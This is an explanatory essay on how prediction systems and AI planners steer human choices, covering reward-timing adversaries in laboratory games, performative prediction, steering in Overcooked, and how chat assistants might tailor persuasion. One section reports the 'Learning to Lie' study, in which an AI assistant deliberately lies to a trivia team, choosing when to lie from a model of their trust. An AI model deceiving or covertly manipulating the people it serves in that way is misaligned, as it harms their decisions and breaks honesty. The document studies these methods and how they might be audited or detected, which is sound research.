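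The store can also estimate the message's effect from old records if it knows how likely each customer was to get a message. Suppose software, rather than a salesperson, had sent last year's messages, with a probability of 80% for each Ann and 20% for each Ben. An analyst could count each messaged Ann as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people and each messaged Ben as 1/0.2 = 5 people, and weight unmessaged customers in the same way, using their probability of not getting a message. The purchase rates would then be 72.5% with the message and 65% without it, which recovers the true effect of 7.5 points. The method fails for any group that the software always or never messaged.

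### Who responds to a nudge

A field experiment shows how much the distinction matters in practice. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed trials with more than 53,000 students at the City University of New York. The university sent randomly chosen students texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for federal financial aid. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%.

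Athey and colleagues then estimated what would have happened if the university had reminded only half the students, chosen in various ways.

| Students who get the reminder | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| A random half | 50% |
| Those least likely to apply anyway | less than a third |
| Those with the largest estimated effects | about 68% |
| Those chosen by a simple model combining predictions and effects | about 75% |

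Sending reminders to the students who seemed to need them most worked less well than choosing students at random. Text messages probably do little for students who have no plan to apply, and work best on those who are already close to applying. Ascarza's work on customers who leave their mobile-phone company supports a similar conclusion. In a paper honoured by the American Marketing Association (2019), she argued that companies should direct their offers at the customers most likely to respond, who may not be the ones most likely to leave.

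The best method in the table assumed that a reminder adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of applying to the chance of not applying. This makes the effect largest for people whose chance of applying is near 50%. Under this rule, a reminder that moves Ben from 40% to 55% would move someone at 5% only to about 9%, and someone at 90% to about 94%. The rule would therefore slightly overestimate the effect on Ann.

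This result suggests that prediction can be useful for steering. The university could choose recipients better by combining a good forecast with a trial that measured how the reminder worked than by using an elaborate method to estimate each student's response directly. But it could not have known from the forecast alone whether to start with the likely applicants or the unlikely ones.

### Why effects on one person are so hard to estimate

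Nobody can observe an individual's treatment effect. Ben either gets the message today or he doesn't, and the store never sees what he would have done in the other case. The 15 points in the example are an average for people who resemble Ben in the store's data.

Averages for small groups are noisy. The 2017 trial had 25,167 students and estimated an average effect of 6.4 points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.6. This error shrinks only with the square root of the number of people, so in a group of about 250 similar students it would be around 6 points, about as large as the effect itself. The more details a store uses to describe Ben, the fewer customers match him, and the noisier their average becomes.

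Athey and colleagues checked whether the differences they had estimated between students also appeared in outcomes they had not used for the estimates. Some did, but an estimated difference of 10 points corresponded to a real difference of only about 5.5 to 8. In advertising, the signal can be even weaker. *The Amenability Framework* (2025) cites a campaign that may influence only 200 or 300 people in every 100,000. If 1% of people buy anyway, a trial with 10,000 people in each group would have a standard error of about 0.15 points, so it could barely detect an average effect of that size. *The Amenability Framework* therefore suggests looking for signs that a person is open to influence, such as interest in the product, instead of trying to estimate the ad's effect on each person.

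A chat assistant could try different messages on Ben over several weeks, which would reveal more about him than a single trial. But by the time Ben reads Friday's message, he has already read Tuesday's, and that may affect his response, so the assistant can't fully separate the effects of the two messages.

### What behaviour alone leaves open

A company cannot, in general, replace experiments by watching each person for longer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that even complete knowledge of how an agent behaves in one setting need not determine what it would do after someone changes that setting.

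Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, called 0 and 1. The outcome also depends on blood pressure, which takes one of two values. An observer has full statistics on treatments, blood pressure and outcomes. Then the AI has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at the value that 40% of the earlier patients had. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit the old statistics exactly. In the first, treatment 1 now succeeds 80% of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 20% of the time. In the second, treatment 1 succeeds 40% of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 80% of the time. The AI will choose the treatment with the higher success rate in its own model, and the observer cannot know which model that is.

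Sometimes the observer can at least rule an option out. When the AI has no other information about the patient, and outcomes are simply good or bad, the theorem reduces to a short test. The observer can be sure that the AI will prefer treatment A to treatment B only if

P(good outcome and *z* | do(A)) + P(bad outcome and *z* | do(B)) > 1

where *z* is the condition that the change imposes, here the fixed blood pressure. Neither term can exceed the frequency of *z* in the old data. If *z* occurred less than half the time under both treatments, the test must fail. In the medical example, the sum is at most 0.6. And if the observer knows that something will change but not how, behaviour rules out nothing at all.

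The theorem is about AI agents, and some of its assumptions fit people better than others. We can reasonably describe a person as acting on some causal picture of the world. But the theorem also assumes that the agent knows the true effects of its actions in the familiar setting, always picks the action with the highest expected benefit, and pursues a benefit the observer can measure. People misjudge probabilities and choose inconsistently, and a store records Ben's purchase but not how much he enjoys the coffee.

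Dropping these assumptions leaves the forecaster with more possible explanations for the same behaviour. The negative result therefore also applies to people, but the test for ruling options out would need changes. Information from outside the original setting does help. Bellot and colleagues show that watching an agent in several experimentally altered settings narrows the possibilities, and a company can also draw on what psychologists know about people in general. For steering, a modest set of experiments may be more useful than years of passively collected records.

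### Two ways a plan can fail

A planner with decent estimates of its effects can still go wrong by relying on its model where the model has no data. Suppose past customers received at most two messages a week, and each message seemed to raise the chance of a sale by 3 percentage points. A model that extends this pattern predicts that ten messages will raise it by 30 points, but when the planner sends ten, the customers block the store. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is used in, and here the plan itself causes it. For the same reason, researchers who try out a steering policy on simulated learners have to test it again on people.

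Prediction errors are a bigger problem in planning than in ordinary forecasting. A planner searches for sequences of actions with unusually high predicted rewards, and some of the highest predictions will be errors about unfamiliar situations. Keeping the plan close to situations in the data reduces this risk but also limits how much the system can change people's choices.

Errors can also mislead a planner in familiar situations. Suppose the store estimates the effects of 1,000 messages that actually have none. If each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, most will fall between −4 and +4. If the errors are also independent and follow a bell curve, the best message will appear to be worth about 6.5 points. The store will pick it because its error was large and favourable, but it won't increase sales.

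The number of candidates grows quickly when a system plans ahead. Ten possible messages at each of three turns make 1,000 sequences. The sequences share messages, so their errors would partly overlap, and the exaggeration would be somewhat smaller than 6.5 points.

Choosing the message with the highest estimated effect can still be worthwhile when messages really differ. If true effects averaged zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winning message would have an estimated effect of about 7.2 points and a true effect of about 1.4, so the store would gain only about a fifth of what it expected. To correct the overestimate, the store can test the winner on new customers, or choose it with one part of the data and evaluate it with another, as Athey and colleagues did with their targeting rules.

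### When a prediction changes the outcome

A prediction can also influence people without any separate attempt to influence them. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it is meant to predict. Their example is a bank that expects a customer to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The prediction affects the customer through the bank's decision, even if the customer never sees it.

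Perdomo and colleagues also analyse a simple model. Suppose, for example, that a group of customers would buy 70% of the time if the company predicted 50%, and that each further percentage point in the prediction raises the true rate by 0.2 points. If the company predicts 70%, 74% buy. It retrains its model and predicts 74%, and then 74.8% buy. Repeated retraining settles at 75%, where the prediction matches the result. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

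A prediction of 75% is accurate, but if the company measures squared error, it gets the best score by predicting about 83%. Only 77% of customers then buy, so the prediction is too high, but the average error still falls from 0.188 to 0.183 because customers' choices have become more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. The improvement is small, but it gives a system rewarded only for accuracy an incentive to influence customers. Ordinary retraining stops at 75%, and a system would find the higher figure only if it took its own influence into account.

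Some predictions make themselves false. If drivers avoid a road because an app predicts a traffic jam there, the road may stay clear. In the most extreme case that Perdomo and colleagues consider, retraining makes a model alternate forever between two wrong answers. Perdomo (2025) later proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that social events can always be predicted accurately, in a certain technical sense, however the predictions affect people. He adds that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, a bank could correctly predict defaults caused by its own interest rates and still serve its customers badly.

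### Making people more predictable

Shmueli and Tafti describe a deliberate version of this process, which they call predict-then-modify. In their fictitious scenario, a ride-sharing platform wants to sell an insurer predictions of how much drivers use an app while driving. After making the predictions, the platform spends a week adjusting notifications to move each driver's behaviour towards the predicted level. The predictions then look impressively accurate. But the demonstration the insurer paid for has made some drivers riskier, when the insurer wanted to avoid risky drivers.

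They split the expected squared error into parts. Without interference it is:

σ² + Bias² + Variance

Here σ² is the unpredictable variation in behaviour, Bias is the gap between true average behaviour and the model's average prediction, and Variance measures how much the model would change with different training data. When the platform changes behaviour by an average amount τ, the error becomes:

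σ̃² + (τ + Bias)² + Variance

The new σ̃² is the variation that remains under the platform's influence. Say drivers use the app 6 times an hour and the model predicts 10, giving a bias of −4. If the other two terms add up to 10, the error is (−4)² + 10 = 26. Notifications that add 4 uses an hour reduce the error to 10 without any improvement in the model. Adding more than 8 uses an hour would raise the error above 26.

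To use this route, the platform still has to know how notifications change behaviour (their treatment effects), or learn it by trial and error. Shmueli and Tafti say they offer no new evidence that platforms do this, but they show that high accuracy on a platform's own users does not prove that the platform merely foresaw what those users would do. An insurer's own A/B tests would probably not reveal that the platform had changed drivers' behaviour, because random assignment spreads the affected drivers across both groups.

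People may also change their behaviour just because they believe a machine has predicted it. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this with 1,305 participants using a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. In the main task, box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. Participants knew about the prediction but did not see it before choosing, and their choice could not change what was in the boxes. Taking both boxes therefore always paid a dollar more than taking only box B.

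In the second study, 45% of participants took only box B when the instructions said an AI's prediction had determined its contents, compared with 15% when the instructions mentioned a random generator. No AI had actually made a prediction. Supposed predictions by a human expert also had an effect. In a third study, which used imagined everyday situations, 37% made the equivalent choice when a human expert had supposedly predicted it, compared with 27% for an AI and 11% with no prediction. If a company bases its forecasts on people who don't know about them, the forecasts could therefore stop working once customers find out.

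Naito and Shirado also had people play five rounds and see the prediction after each one. The supposed AI never changed its prediction for a player, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, which they interpret as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Ordinary learning could explain much of this. When the AI always predicted that players would take both boxes, box B was always empty, so they had good reason to start taking both. When it always predicted that players would take only box B, they did not become more likely to do so. Still, 31% of the players who were always predicted to take both boxes took only box B in the last round, after seeing it empty four times.

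## How planning systems have steered choices in laboratory games

Researchers have tested every step from predicting choices to changing them in simple games where a computer sets the reward schedule, which is the order in which it places rewards on the options. In one game, the player has two buttons that pay equally often overall. Two teams have each got people to press a target button about 70% of the time just by timing the rewards. The games leave out most of what complicates a real purchase, which makes it easier to see why the steering works.

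### Practising on a simulated player

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, set out a general recipe for building a system that steers people in such games. They call the system an adversary, although it can also pursue goals that are good for the player. The recipe has four steps:

1. Record people playing the ordinary version of the game, in which nobody tries to steer them.
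2. Train a recurrent neural network to predict each player's next choice from their earlier choices, their rewards and what was on the screen. This network is the learner model.
3. Freeze the learner model so that it stops changing, and let the adversary play against it many times. The adversary decides what the simulated player sees or wins, and scores points when that player does what the researchers want. Reinforcement learning strengthens the decisions that bring in more points over the whole game.
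4. Use the trained adversary on new people.

Two of the three experiments used a closed loop. In step 4, the learner model no longer made choices. It used the real person's choices to update its internal state, a short list of numbers that summarises the person's history. The adversary used those numbers to select the next reward. In an open loop, the adversary receives no information about the person's responses.

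Practising on real people would have been slow and expensive. For the two-button game, the researchers tried 18 combinations of training settings, checked each at nine points during training, and ran 2,000 simulated games for each check. The checks alone took 324,000 games. Running those games with people, at the 40 cents the researchers paid each participant, would have cost about $130,000 before bonuses.

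Some systems learn directly from their users. *Cognitive Exoskeleton* (2025) mentions a health programme that kept improving its interventions using data such as changes in people's step counts. But modern reinforcement learning needs far more data than people can easily provide, so *Cognitive Exoskeleton* also trains a simulated user first.

The main risk of this shortcut is distribution shift, because the learner model is trained only on ordinary play and the adversary may push it into situations missing from its training data. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to limit this problem. The network that modeled human players in the two-button game had ten internal units.

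### Two buttons and fifty rewards

In the two-button game, a person chooses between two squares on a screen 100 times. After each choice, they see a smiley face if they have won a cent and a sad face if they have won nothing. Before each choice, the adversary decides whether the left square, the right square, both or neither will pay. One square is the target. The adversary must place exactly 25 rewards on each square, so it cannot make the target pay more often.

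Timing matters because players never find out what the other square would have paid. Take a simulated player who follows the simple learning rule described earlier, with a learning rate of 0.5, and who starts by giving both squares a value of 0. The player chooses the target with probability

P(target) = 1 / (1 + e^(−3(*V*ₜ − *V*ₒ)))

where *V*ₜ is the value of the target and *V*ₒ the value of the other square. The 3 is the player's sensitivity, which sets how strongly a difference in value affects the choice. At the start, the probability is 0.50. If the player picks the target and wins, its value rises to 0.5 and the probability of choosing it again rises to about 0.82.

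This is a good moment for the adversary to put a reward on the other square, because the player has only an 18% chance of finding it, compared with 50% in the first round. If the adversary makes both squares pay and the player picks the target again, the target's value rises to 0.75 and the probability of the player picking it next time rises to about 90%. The adversary has then used one of the 25 rewards it must place on the other square without the player knowing about it. If the player picks the other square instead, both values are 0.5 and the adversary has lost its advantage.

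Dezfouli and colleagues trained their learner model on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. The adversary did better against the learner model, which chose the target 76.4% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that differences between the two groups of people may explain the gap. Errors in the learner model's predictions could also explain part of it.

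In simulated games, the adversary usually began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the player was choosing the target consistently, the adversary rewarded it only occasionally, which saved rewards for later, and used up the other square's rewards while the player was unlikely to find them. If the player switched to the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. If a player tended to try the other square once, find nothing and go straight back to the target, the adversary put a reward on the other square just after each such visit.

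The players had reason to choose the target, because it looked better from the rewards they found and they could not see the rest. The same method led Q-learners, which are programs that follow the simple learning rule above and have no human weaknesses, to choose the target 73.4% of the time. Much of the effect therefore comes from controlling the evidence a learner receives, which would mislead even a fairly sensible learner.

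Still, the details of the schedule depended on who was playing. Against Q-learners, the adversary placed a few rewards on the target in the first half of the game and none on the other square. Under the rule above, a square that has never given a reward keeps a value of 0, so the player cannot come to prefer it. This tactic doesn't work as well on people. Dezfouli and colleagues tested each adversary on the kind of player it was not built for, using learner models instead of real players.

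| Adversary trained to steer | Simulated people choose the target | Simulated Q-learners choose the target |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Q-learners | 58.1% | 73.8% |

An adversary trained on players unlike those it faces does little better than chance. The earlier results about prediction therefore matter more for steering, because a planner with a poor model of people may lose most of its effect.

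### Mistakes and repayments

The second experiment used a go/no-go task, in which people press the space bar when a common picture appears, such as an orange circle, and hold back when a rare one appears, such as a blue triangle. People were supposed to hold back on 35 of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the pictures, not the rewards, and its goal was to cause as many mistakes as possible.

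This adversary worked in an open loop, which means it chose the order of the pictures for people without observing their responses. It relied entirely on patterns that the learner model had found in the responses of 770 earlier participants. It placed more of the rare pictures towards the end, when people were more likely to get them wrong, but still spread them out because people could easily stay alert for a short cluster. The 139 people who faced this order made 11.7 mistakes on average, while people who saw a random order made 9.5. Two extra mistakes in 350 trials is a small effect, but it is an increase of nearly a quarter.

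The third experiment was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a human investor received 20 units of money and could send any amount to a trustee. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the trustee returned 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tripled sum. Dezfouli and colleagues first had 232 people play against a trustee that returned random proportions, then trained the learner model on their choices. These people tended to invest more after a generous repayment.

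The researchers then trained two adversaries to play the trustee. One maximised its own profit, which in each round was the tripled investment minus the repayment. The other received its score only at the end of the game, and lost points for any difference between its total earnings and the investor's.

The profit-seeking adversary began with high repayments. If an investor sent only 4 units, the adversary, as trustee, received 12. By returning 75%, it gave back 9 and kept 3, which left the investor 5 units better off that round than if they had sent nothing. This was a cheap way to encourage larger investments. The adversary later cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

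The fair adversary also encouraged investment at first, because an investor who sends fewer than 5 units stays ahead whatever the trustee does. Once people invested more, it adjusted its repayments to the amount they sent. For example, an investor who sent 10 units typically got back about a third of the 30 the trustee received, leaving both players with about 20.

In tests on 209 people, the profit-seeking adversary earned more than either the fair adversary or the random trustee. The fair adversary, tested on 155 people, left the smallest gap in earnings. The two adversaries differed only in how the researchers scored them. The same method can therefore serve a selfish goal or a fair one, but the experiment did not test which goal a system would have if nobody had set one.

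### The Choice Engineering Competition

Dezfouli and colleagues took the two-button game from an academic contest. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) invited researchers to design reward schedules that would get people to choose a target button as often as possible. They wanted to know whether mathematical models of choice work better for this than psychological rules of thumb. They call the use of such models choice engineering, and contrast it with choice architecture, the approach behind Thaler's nudges.

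There are about 6 × 10^46 ways to place 25 rewards on each side over 100 rounds, far too many to test on people. With a model of players' choices, a designer can search for schedules that should work well and test only those. Dan and Loewenstein used simulated Q-learners to show what this might achieve, comparing fixed schedules, which are the same for every player, with adaptive schedules, which respond to each player's choices.

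| Basis of the schedule | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb: reward the target early and the other side late | 55% | not tested |
| Correct model of the player (Q-learning) | 64% | 70% |
| Wrong model of the player (CATIE) | 53% | 52% |

The figures measure how often the simulated players chose the target. Planning with the correct model beat the rule of thumb, but planning with the wrong model did worse, even when the schedule could adapt. The wrong model was CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration), a model of human choice that combines several tendencies, such as repeating the previous choice and following recent trends. It was wrong here only because the simulated players were Q-learners.

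The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 people. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe one entry, RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They designed it expecting people to be drawn to regular patterns, even when following the pattern brought no extra money.

RaCaS began by rewarding every second press of the target button. From round 12 it rewarded every third press, and later every fourth and then every fifth, before making rewards more frequent again. A player who stayed with the target could work out the pattern and test it. If the player tried the other button, the pattern stopped until they had returned to the target for a while. After ten presses without a reward, RaCaS switched to an easier pattern to win the player back. It placed most of the other button's rewards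 at moments when it predicted the player would be waiting for a reward on the target, and any left over in the final rounds.

The 262 people who played against RaCaS pressed the target 69.8% of the time. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues entered two slightly different versions, which reached 70.4% and 69.2%, and both beat every other entry. The overall result matches the 70% that Dezfouli and colleagues achieved with a trained learner model in the same game and for the same pay. The two systems never competed directly, but evidently a good idea about people in general, together with information about what the player has just done, can be enough to steer choices without a detailed predictive model.

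It is less clear that people chose the target because they liked the pattern. RaCaS also hid rewards on the other button, just as the adversary did. The less often players tried that button, the easier it was to hide rewards there, and the worse it looked when they did try it. Some of the preference for the target would probably have appeared without any pattern. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues add that players may have valued a feeling of control or wanted to avoid uncertainty, and their experiment cannot separate these explanations.

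### Why both approaches claim to have won

The organisers' paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), seems to reach the opposite conclusion, reporting that choice engineering was the most successful approach. Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), a university announcement, says the winning schedule was based on CATIE and clearly beat schedules based on Q-learning or intuition. But RaCaS was based on a qualitative idea and, according to its designers, beat everything else.

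The two claims are most likely about different contests. Dan and Loewenstein announced in 2019 that they would judge fixed and adaptive schedules separately, and RaCaS was adaptive. If the organisers' conclusion covers only fixed schedules, a CATIE schedule could have won the fixed-schedule contest while RaCaS scored highest overall. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues mention a 2023 preprint about the fixed-schedule contest alone, which fits this reading.

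If so, neither result settles whether models are better than intuition. RaCaS had an advantage over fixed schedules because it could see what each player did. Allowing for chance, one version beat the leading fixed schedule by between 3 and 8 percentage points and the other by between 2 and 7. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, letting a schedule adapt added 6 points without changing the model behind it, so adaptation alone could explain RaCaS's whole lead. The RaCaS team also entered two fixed schedules, which did worse than RaCaS, but they may have relied on different ideas.

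A fairer comparison would test an adaptive schedule based on CATIE against RaCaS. The results so far more strongly support the more modest conclusion that watching a person's responses makes steering easier. A chat assistant or an online store can watch those responses very easily.

### What the players lost

A player who always presses the same button wins exactly 25 rewards, since each button has 25. A player who presses at random also wins 25 on average. Players can win more by noticing when a button has stopped giving rewards and switching to the other.

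People who played against RaCaS won about as much as they would have by choosing at random. Those who made between 40% and 60% of their presses on the target won 28 rewards on average, while the rest won 24.6. This comparison doesn't prove that favouring one button made players win less, because attentive players might both explore more and win more. But the organisers assigned people to entries at random, and RaCaS was among the entries whose players earned least. Against the other entries, players within the same range won 30.6 on average, and those outside it won 28.6.

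Part of the loss came at the end of the game, when RaCaS had to place any rewards still required for the other button. Players who were still willing to explore found some of these rewards, while those who had settled on the target mostly missed them.

The evenly divided RaCaS players and the others differed in earnings by about 3.4 cents, so the harm was small. The result matters because the schedule moved players towards a habit that earned them less, even though they were trying to win as much as possible.

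### Who resists

People varied widely around the 70% average. Some RaCaS players chose the target almost every time, and others hardly favoured it. A company that could predict who would be easy to steer could focus on those people, and a regulator could use the same information to protect them.

George, Iyer and colleagues, in *Attractor Inversion*, tried to make such predictions by reanalysing behaviour in the two-button and go/no-go games. They fitted recurrent networks with only four internal units, small enough for a researcher to study how they work. They then looked for each network's fixed points, which are levels of preference that would stay the same if one event kept repeating, such as pressing a button without winning.

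The fixed point after repeated losses on one of the buttons was −0.24 on the log-odds scale in ordinary play and +1.11 under the adversary. If these are the log-odds of choosing that button, they correspond to choosing it about 44% and 75% of the time, so ordinary players would drift away from a button that kept losing, while steered players would stay with it. George and colleagues conclude that the adversary changed how people responded to rewards in general, rather than only pushing individual choices.

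That may be right, but a fixed point is a property of the fitted model, and real players never face an endless series of identical events. In Dezfouli and colleagues' go/no-go experiment, most people still held back most of the time when they were supposed to, making only 11.7 mistakes on average across 35 pictures. Yet the fixed point for these rare pictures moved from −2.81 to +1.32, which could be misread as a change from usually holding back to usually pressing the key.

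George and colleagues also report that a player's fixed point at baseline predicted how susceptible they were to steering. The correlation of −0.60 means it accounted for a little over a third of the variation between people. About 36% of players resisted, and they tended to be nearly indifferent between the options at baseline.

This correlation is strong for a study of individual behaviour, but if susceptibility means the change from a player's baseline, random error alone can produce a negative correlation. If the model happens to estimate someone's baseline too low, that person will appear to have moved further upwards under the adversary than they really did. A better test would measure people's baselines first, predict who will be steered, and check the predictions in a new experiment.

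A proposed audit uses the same method. An auditor would fit a small network to a platform's records of each user's behaviour, calculate the fixed point after repeated losses, and compare it with the range found among people nobody is steering. Fixed points outside that range would suggest that the platform is using rewards to steer those users.

An audit like this could detect steering that is not visible in any single reward. But the auditor would need the platform's records of choices and rewards, and a group of comparable users who are not subject to the same system. People's behaviour also changes for innocent reasons, such as an improvement in the product, so an unusual fixed point would justify further investigation but would not prove manipulation.

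### How closely the games resemble ordinary choices

The two-button game is good evidence that timing alone can change choices. Both buttons had the same number of equal rewards, so the target button's overall payout can't explain why people preferred it. But players also had no reason to prefer the other button. A shift from 50% to 70% among indifferent people doesn't show how hard it would be to get someone who has drunk tea every morning for thirty years to choose coffee.

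Limiting the player to two options also helps the adversary. A player who gives up on one button has to press the other, whereas a shopper can look at other products or leave.

The effect of the small stakes is harder to judge. People would probably explore more, or ask someone for advice, if a wrong choice cost them a month's rent. But many online choices, such as which video to watch next, are as small and frequent as those in the game. None of these experiments compared small rewards with large ones, so the results apply more safely to minor repeated choices than to major decisions.

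The most unusual feature of these games is probably the experimenters' control over rewards. Their programs determined whether each press earned a reward, and players had no other source of information. A streaming service can choose which films to suggest, but not how much a viewer enjoys them. A mobile game that hands out prizes, or a social app that can choose when to deliver notifications, has control more like that of the experimenters' programs.

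Players also didn't know that a program was timing the rewards to influence them. None of the tests included a comparison group of players who had been warned, so they don't show how much of the effect depends on secrecy. In the trust game, people could see each repayment and respond to it, but the profit-seeking adversary still earned more than the random trustee.

### Steering a partner in a shared task

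*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) used a richer game, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The researchers trained an AI partner by offline reinforcement learning, which uses existing records, without trying anything out on people. The system estimates directly from those records how much reward each action will eventually lead to, so it doesn't need a separate learner model.

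The records showed pairs of people playing together, but contained no successful examples of the influence needed for the new tasks. Hong and colleagues' method can still discover ways to influence a player by combining pieces of different games. In one game, a player might put a plate on the counter because they want to fetch onions. In another, a player might notice a plate nearby, pick it up and forget what they were doing. From these two events, the method can infer that putting a plate next to a partner may get them to serve the soup.

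To guard against the planning errors described in the previous section, Hong and colleagues used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are unusual in the records.

Hong and colleagues changed the scoring in a cooking game to create tasks where influence would help. In one kitchen, a soup made only of tomatoes was worth twice as much, and in another, a soup counted double if the human delivered it. A person playing by the usual rules has no reason to prefer tomatoes or to insist on delivering the soup, so the AI partner can raise the score by changing what the person does. They report that the AI learned to steer people towards better performance, even on new tasks.

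The system can also plan to change how its partner will choose later in the game. For example, it might block the way to the onions several times, until the partner decides to use only tomatoes. Blocking the onions after that would waste time. The system can recognise the change by estimating the partner's current strategy from their behaviour, and then move on to something else.

The AI has less power in Overcooked than in the two-button game. It cannot decide what the person will win, and can influence them only by acting in the kitchen they share. But the players have the same goal, and a partner who takes a nearby plate loses nothing by cooperating. Success in Overcooked is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on someone with opposing interests.

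### Planning for groups

Researchers have also used simulated people to design systems that help groups cooperate. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* trained its planner on bots whose choices followed simple formulas, which shows that a learner model doesn't have to be a large neural network. Each bot had a randomly chosen tendency to cooperate and decided whether to accept the planner's recommendations.

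*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* addresses the problem of learner models trained only on ordinary play. In this experiment, groups of people drew on a shared resource while an AI system managed it. The researchers tested a first system on human groups, then used the new data to train better virtual players. These data included 453 further groups and examples of play under effective management, including the first system's. The researchers then trained a second system on the improved virtual players and tested it with people.

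The second system produced a larger total surplus than a rival rule, with 80 human groups playing under each, but the surplus was less equally divided. Simulations with the virtual players had roughly predicted both results. In 2020, Dezfouli and colleagues had suggested the same cycle of testing the adversary and retraining the learner model on what people do. A company with a constant supply of users could use the data from each round of steering for the next.

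A system can also influence choices by removing some of the options. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,600 people in a game about controlling wildfires. At each step, an AI agent narrowed the set of possible actions, and the person chose from those that remained. People with this help scored about 30% better than people playing alone and more than 2% better than the AI agent by itself, so their own judgement evidently still contributed something. A system could also narrow the options to serve a different goal, but this experiment tested only a helpful one.

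### An assistant that lies to its team

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) gave an AI assistant a harmful goal and let it base its plans on people's trust. Twenty-five teams of three students each played 25 rounds of a trivia game. In each round, the players answered a question, saw the AI's answer, discussed it, and divided points among themselves and the AI according to how much they trusted each answer. The team scored the points it had given to whoever answered correctly.

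For the first ten rounds, the AI was correct 75% of the time. In the remaining fifteen, it tried to lower the team's score. When it lied, it gave the same wrong answer as the player who had been most accurate so far, which made the answer more believable. But a lie would reduce the team's trust in it and make later lies less effective, so it had to choose when to lie.

To do this, it used a model of how trust changes. In one version, the average trust in the AI before comparing it with the other players is

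(1 + *w*ₛ*n*ₛ) / (2 + *w*ₛ*n*ₛ + *w*_f *n*_f)

where *n*ₛ and *n*_f count its correct and incorrect answers, and the two *w* terms set how strongly people respond to each. If both are 1, an AI with eight correct answers and two incorrect ones has a trust level of 0.75. A lie lowers this to about 0.69, while another correct answer raises it to about 0.77. The planner has to decide whether the damage from a lie now is worth the influence it loses in later rounds.

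Musaffar and colleagues compared this formula with a small neural network trained on how teams had divided their points. The network predicted the points better, and the version of the AI that used it planned five rounds ahead. Teams facing this version scored significantly less than they had in the first ten rounds. The drop for teams facing the formula-based version could have been due to chance. The difference between the two attacks was also statistically significant, so a better predictive model helped the AI do more harm.

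The experiment had no comparison group with an AI that made the same number of mistakes at random, so some of the damage may have come from the assistant being wrong more often rather than from careful planning. Comparing the two versions gives better evidence that prediction mattered, though only 12 teams faced one and 13 the other.

The players gave fewer points to the AI's answers as it made more mistakes, but not soon enough to prevent the loss, and they did not learn to rely more on their best teammate. The game revealed the correct answer after every round, an advantage that people often lack. The AI depended on the same feedback to predict the players' trust. Musaffar and colleagues think this makes the attack largely ineffective in real situations, where it may take a long time to find out whether advice was right.

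## How language models steer decisions in conversation

The adversary in the two-button game had only four options before each press, while a chat assistant chooses among sentences. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of twenty words. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones for any planner to score one by one, or for any company to measure the treatment effect of each in a trial.

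A language model builds its reply in small steps. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next word, or piece of a word, given the conversation so far, and picks one of the likelier ones. A sales goal in the operator's instructions changes those probabilities. Because the model has learned from enormous numbers of advertisements, negotiations and arguments, text that suits the goal becomes more likely without the model searching through alternative replies.

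The model of the user is harder to find in a language model than in the games, where the learner model was a separate network that researchers could freeze, test and replace. The language model's knowledge of how people respond is spread across the same parameters that handle its grammar. Planning can take several forms. Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, which may include guesses about the user and a comparison of approaches. Other models reply at once, and any foresight they have comes from training. A developer could also add an explicit planner, which would collect several draft replies, have a second model predict the user's response to each, and send the most promising one.

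### Telling a plan from general persuasiveness

A language model can write a persuasive reply without predicting anything about its reader, just as a good leaflet can persuade people its author never met. So an experiment has to separate the effect of tailoring a reply to the reader from the effect of writing well.

Researchers can test how much an assistant's persuasion depends on its picture of each user by swapping messages between users. Suppose an assistant writes to 1,000 airline customers to promote a voucher, and half of them receive a message written for another customer. Without any message, 10% would take the voucher. If 30% take it after reading their own message and 29% after reading someone else's, the assistant is good at selling vouchers, but its picture of each customer adds almost nothing. If only 20% take it after reading someone else's message, half of the effect comes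 from fitting the message to the customer. In a longer conversation, researchers could instead swap the description of the user that the model receives.

Detecting foresight requires a different test. A model that plans ahead will sometimes open with a move that achieves nothing by itself, such as agreeing with the user's doubts to win trust. If a model makes such moves but stops when it knows it has only one reply, it was probably taking later replies into account.

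A model could write out a plan in its reasoning and then reply exactly as it would have without one. Researchers can edit the plan to check whether it affects the reply. If they replace "this customer is in a hurry" with "this customer has plenty of time" and the reply stays the same, the plan had no effect.

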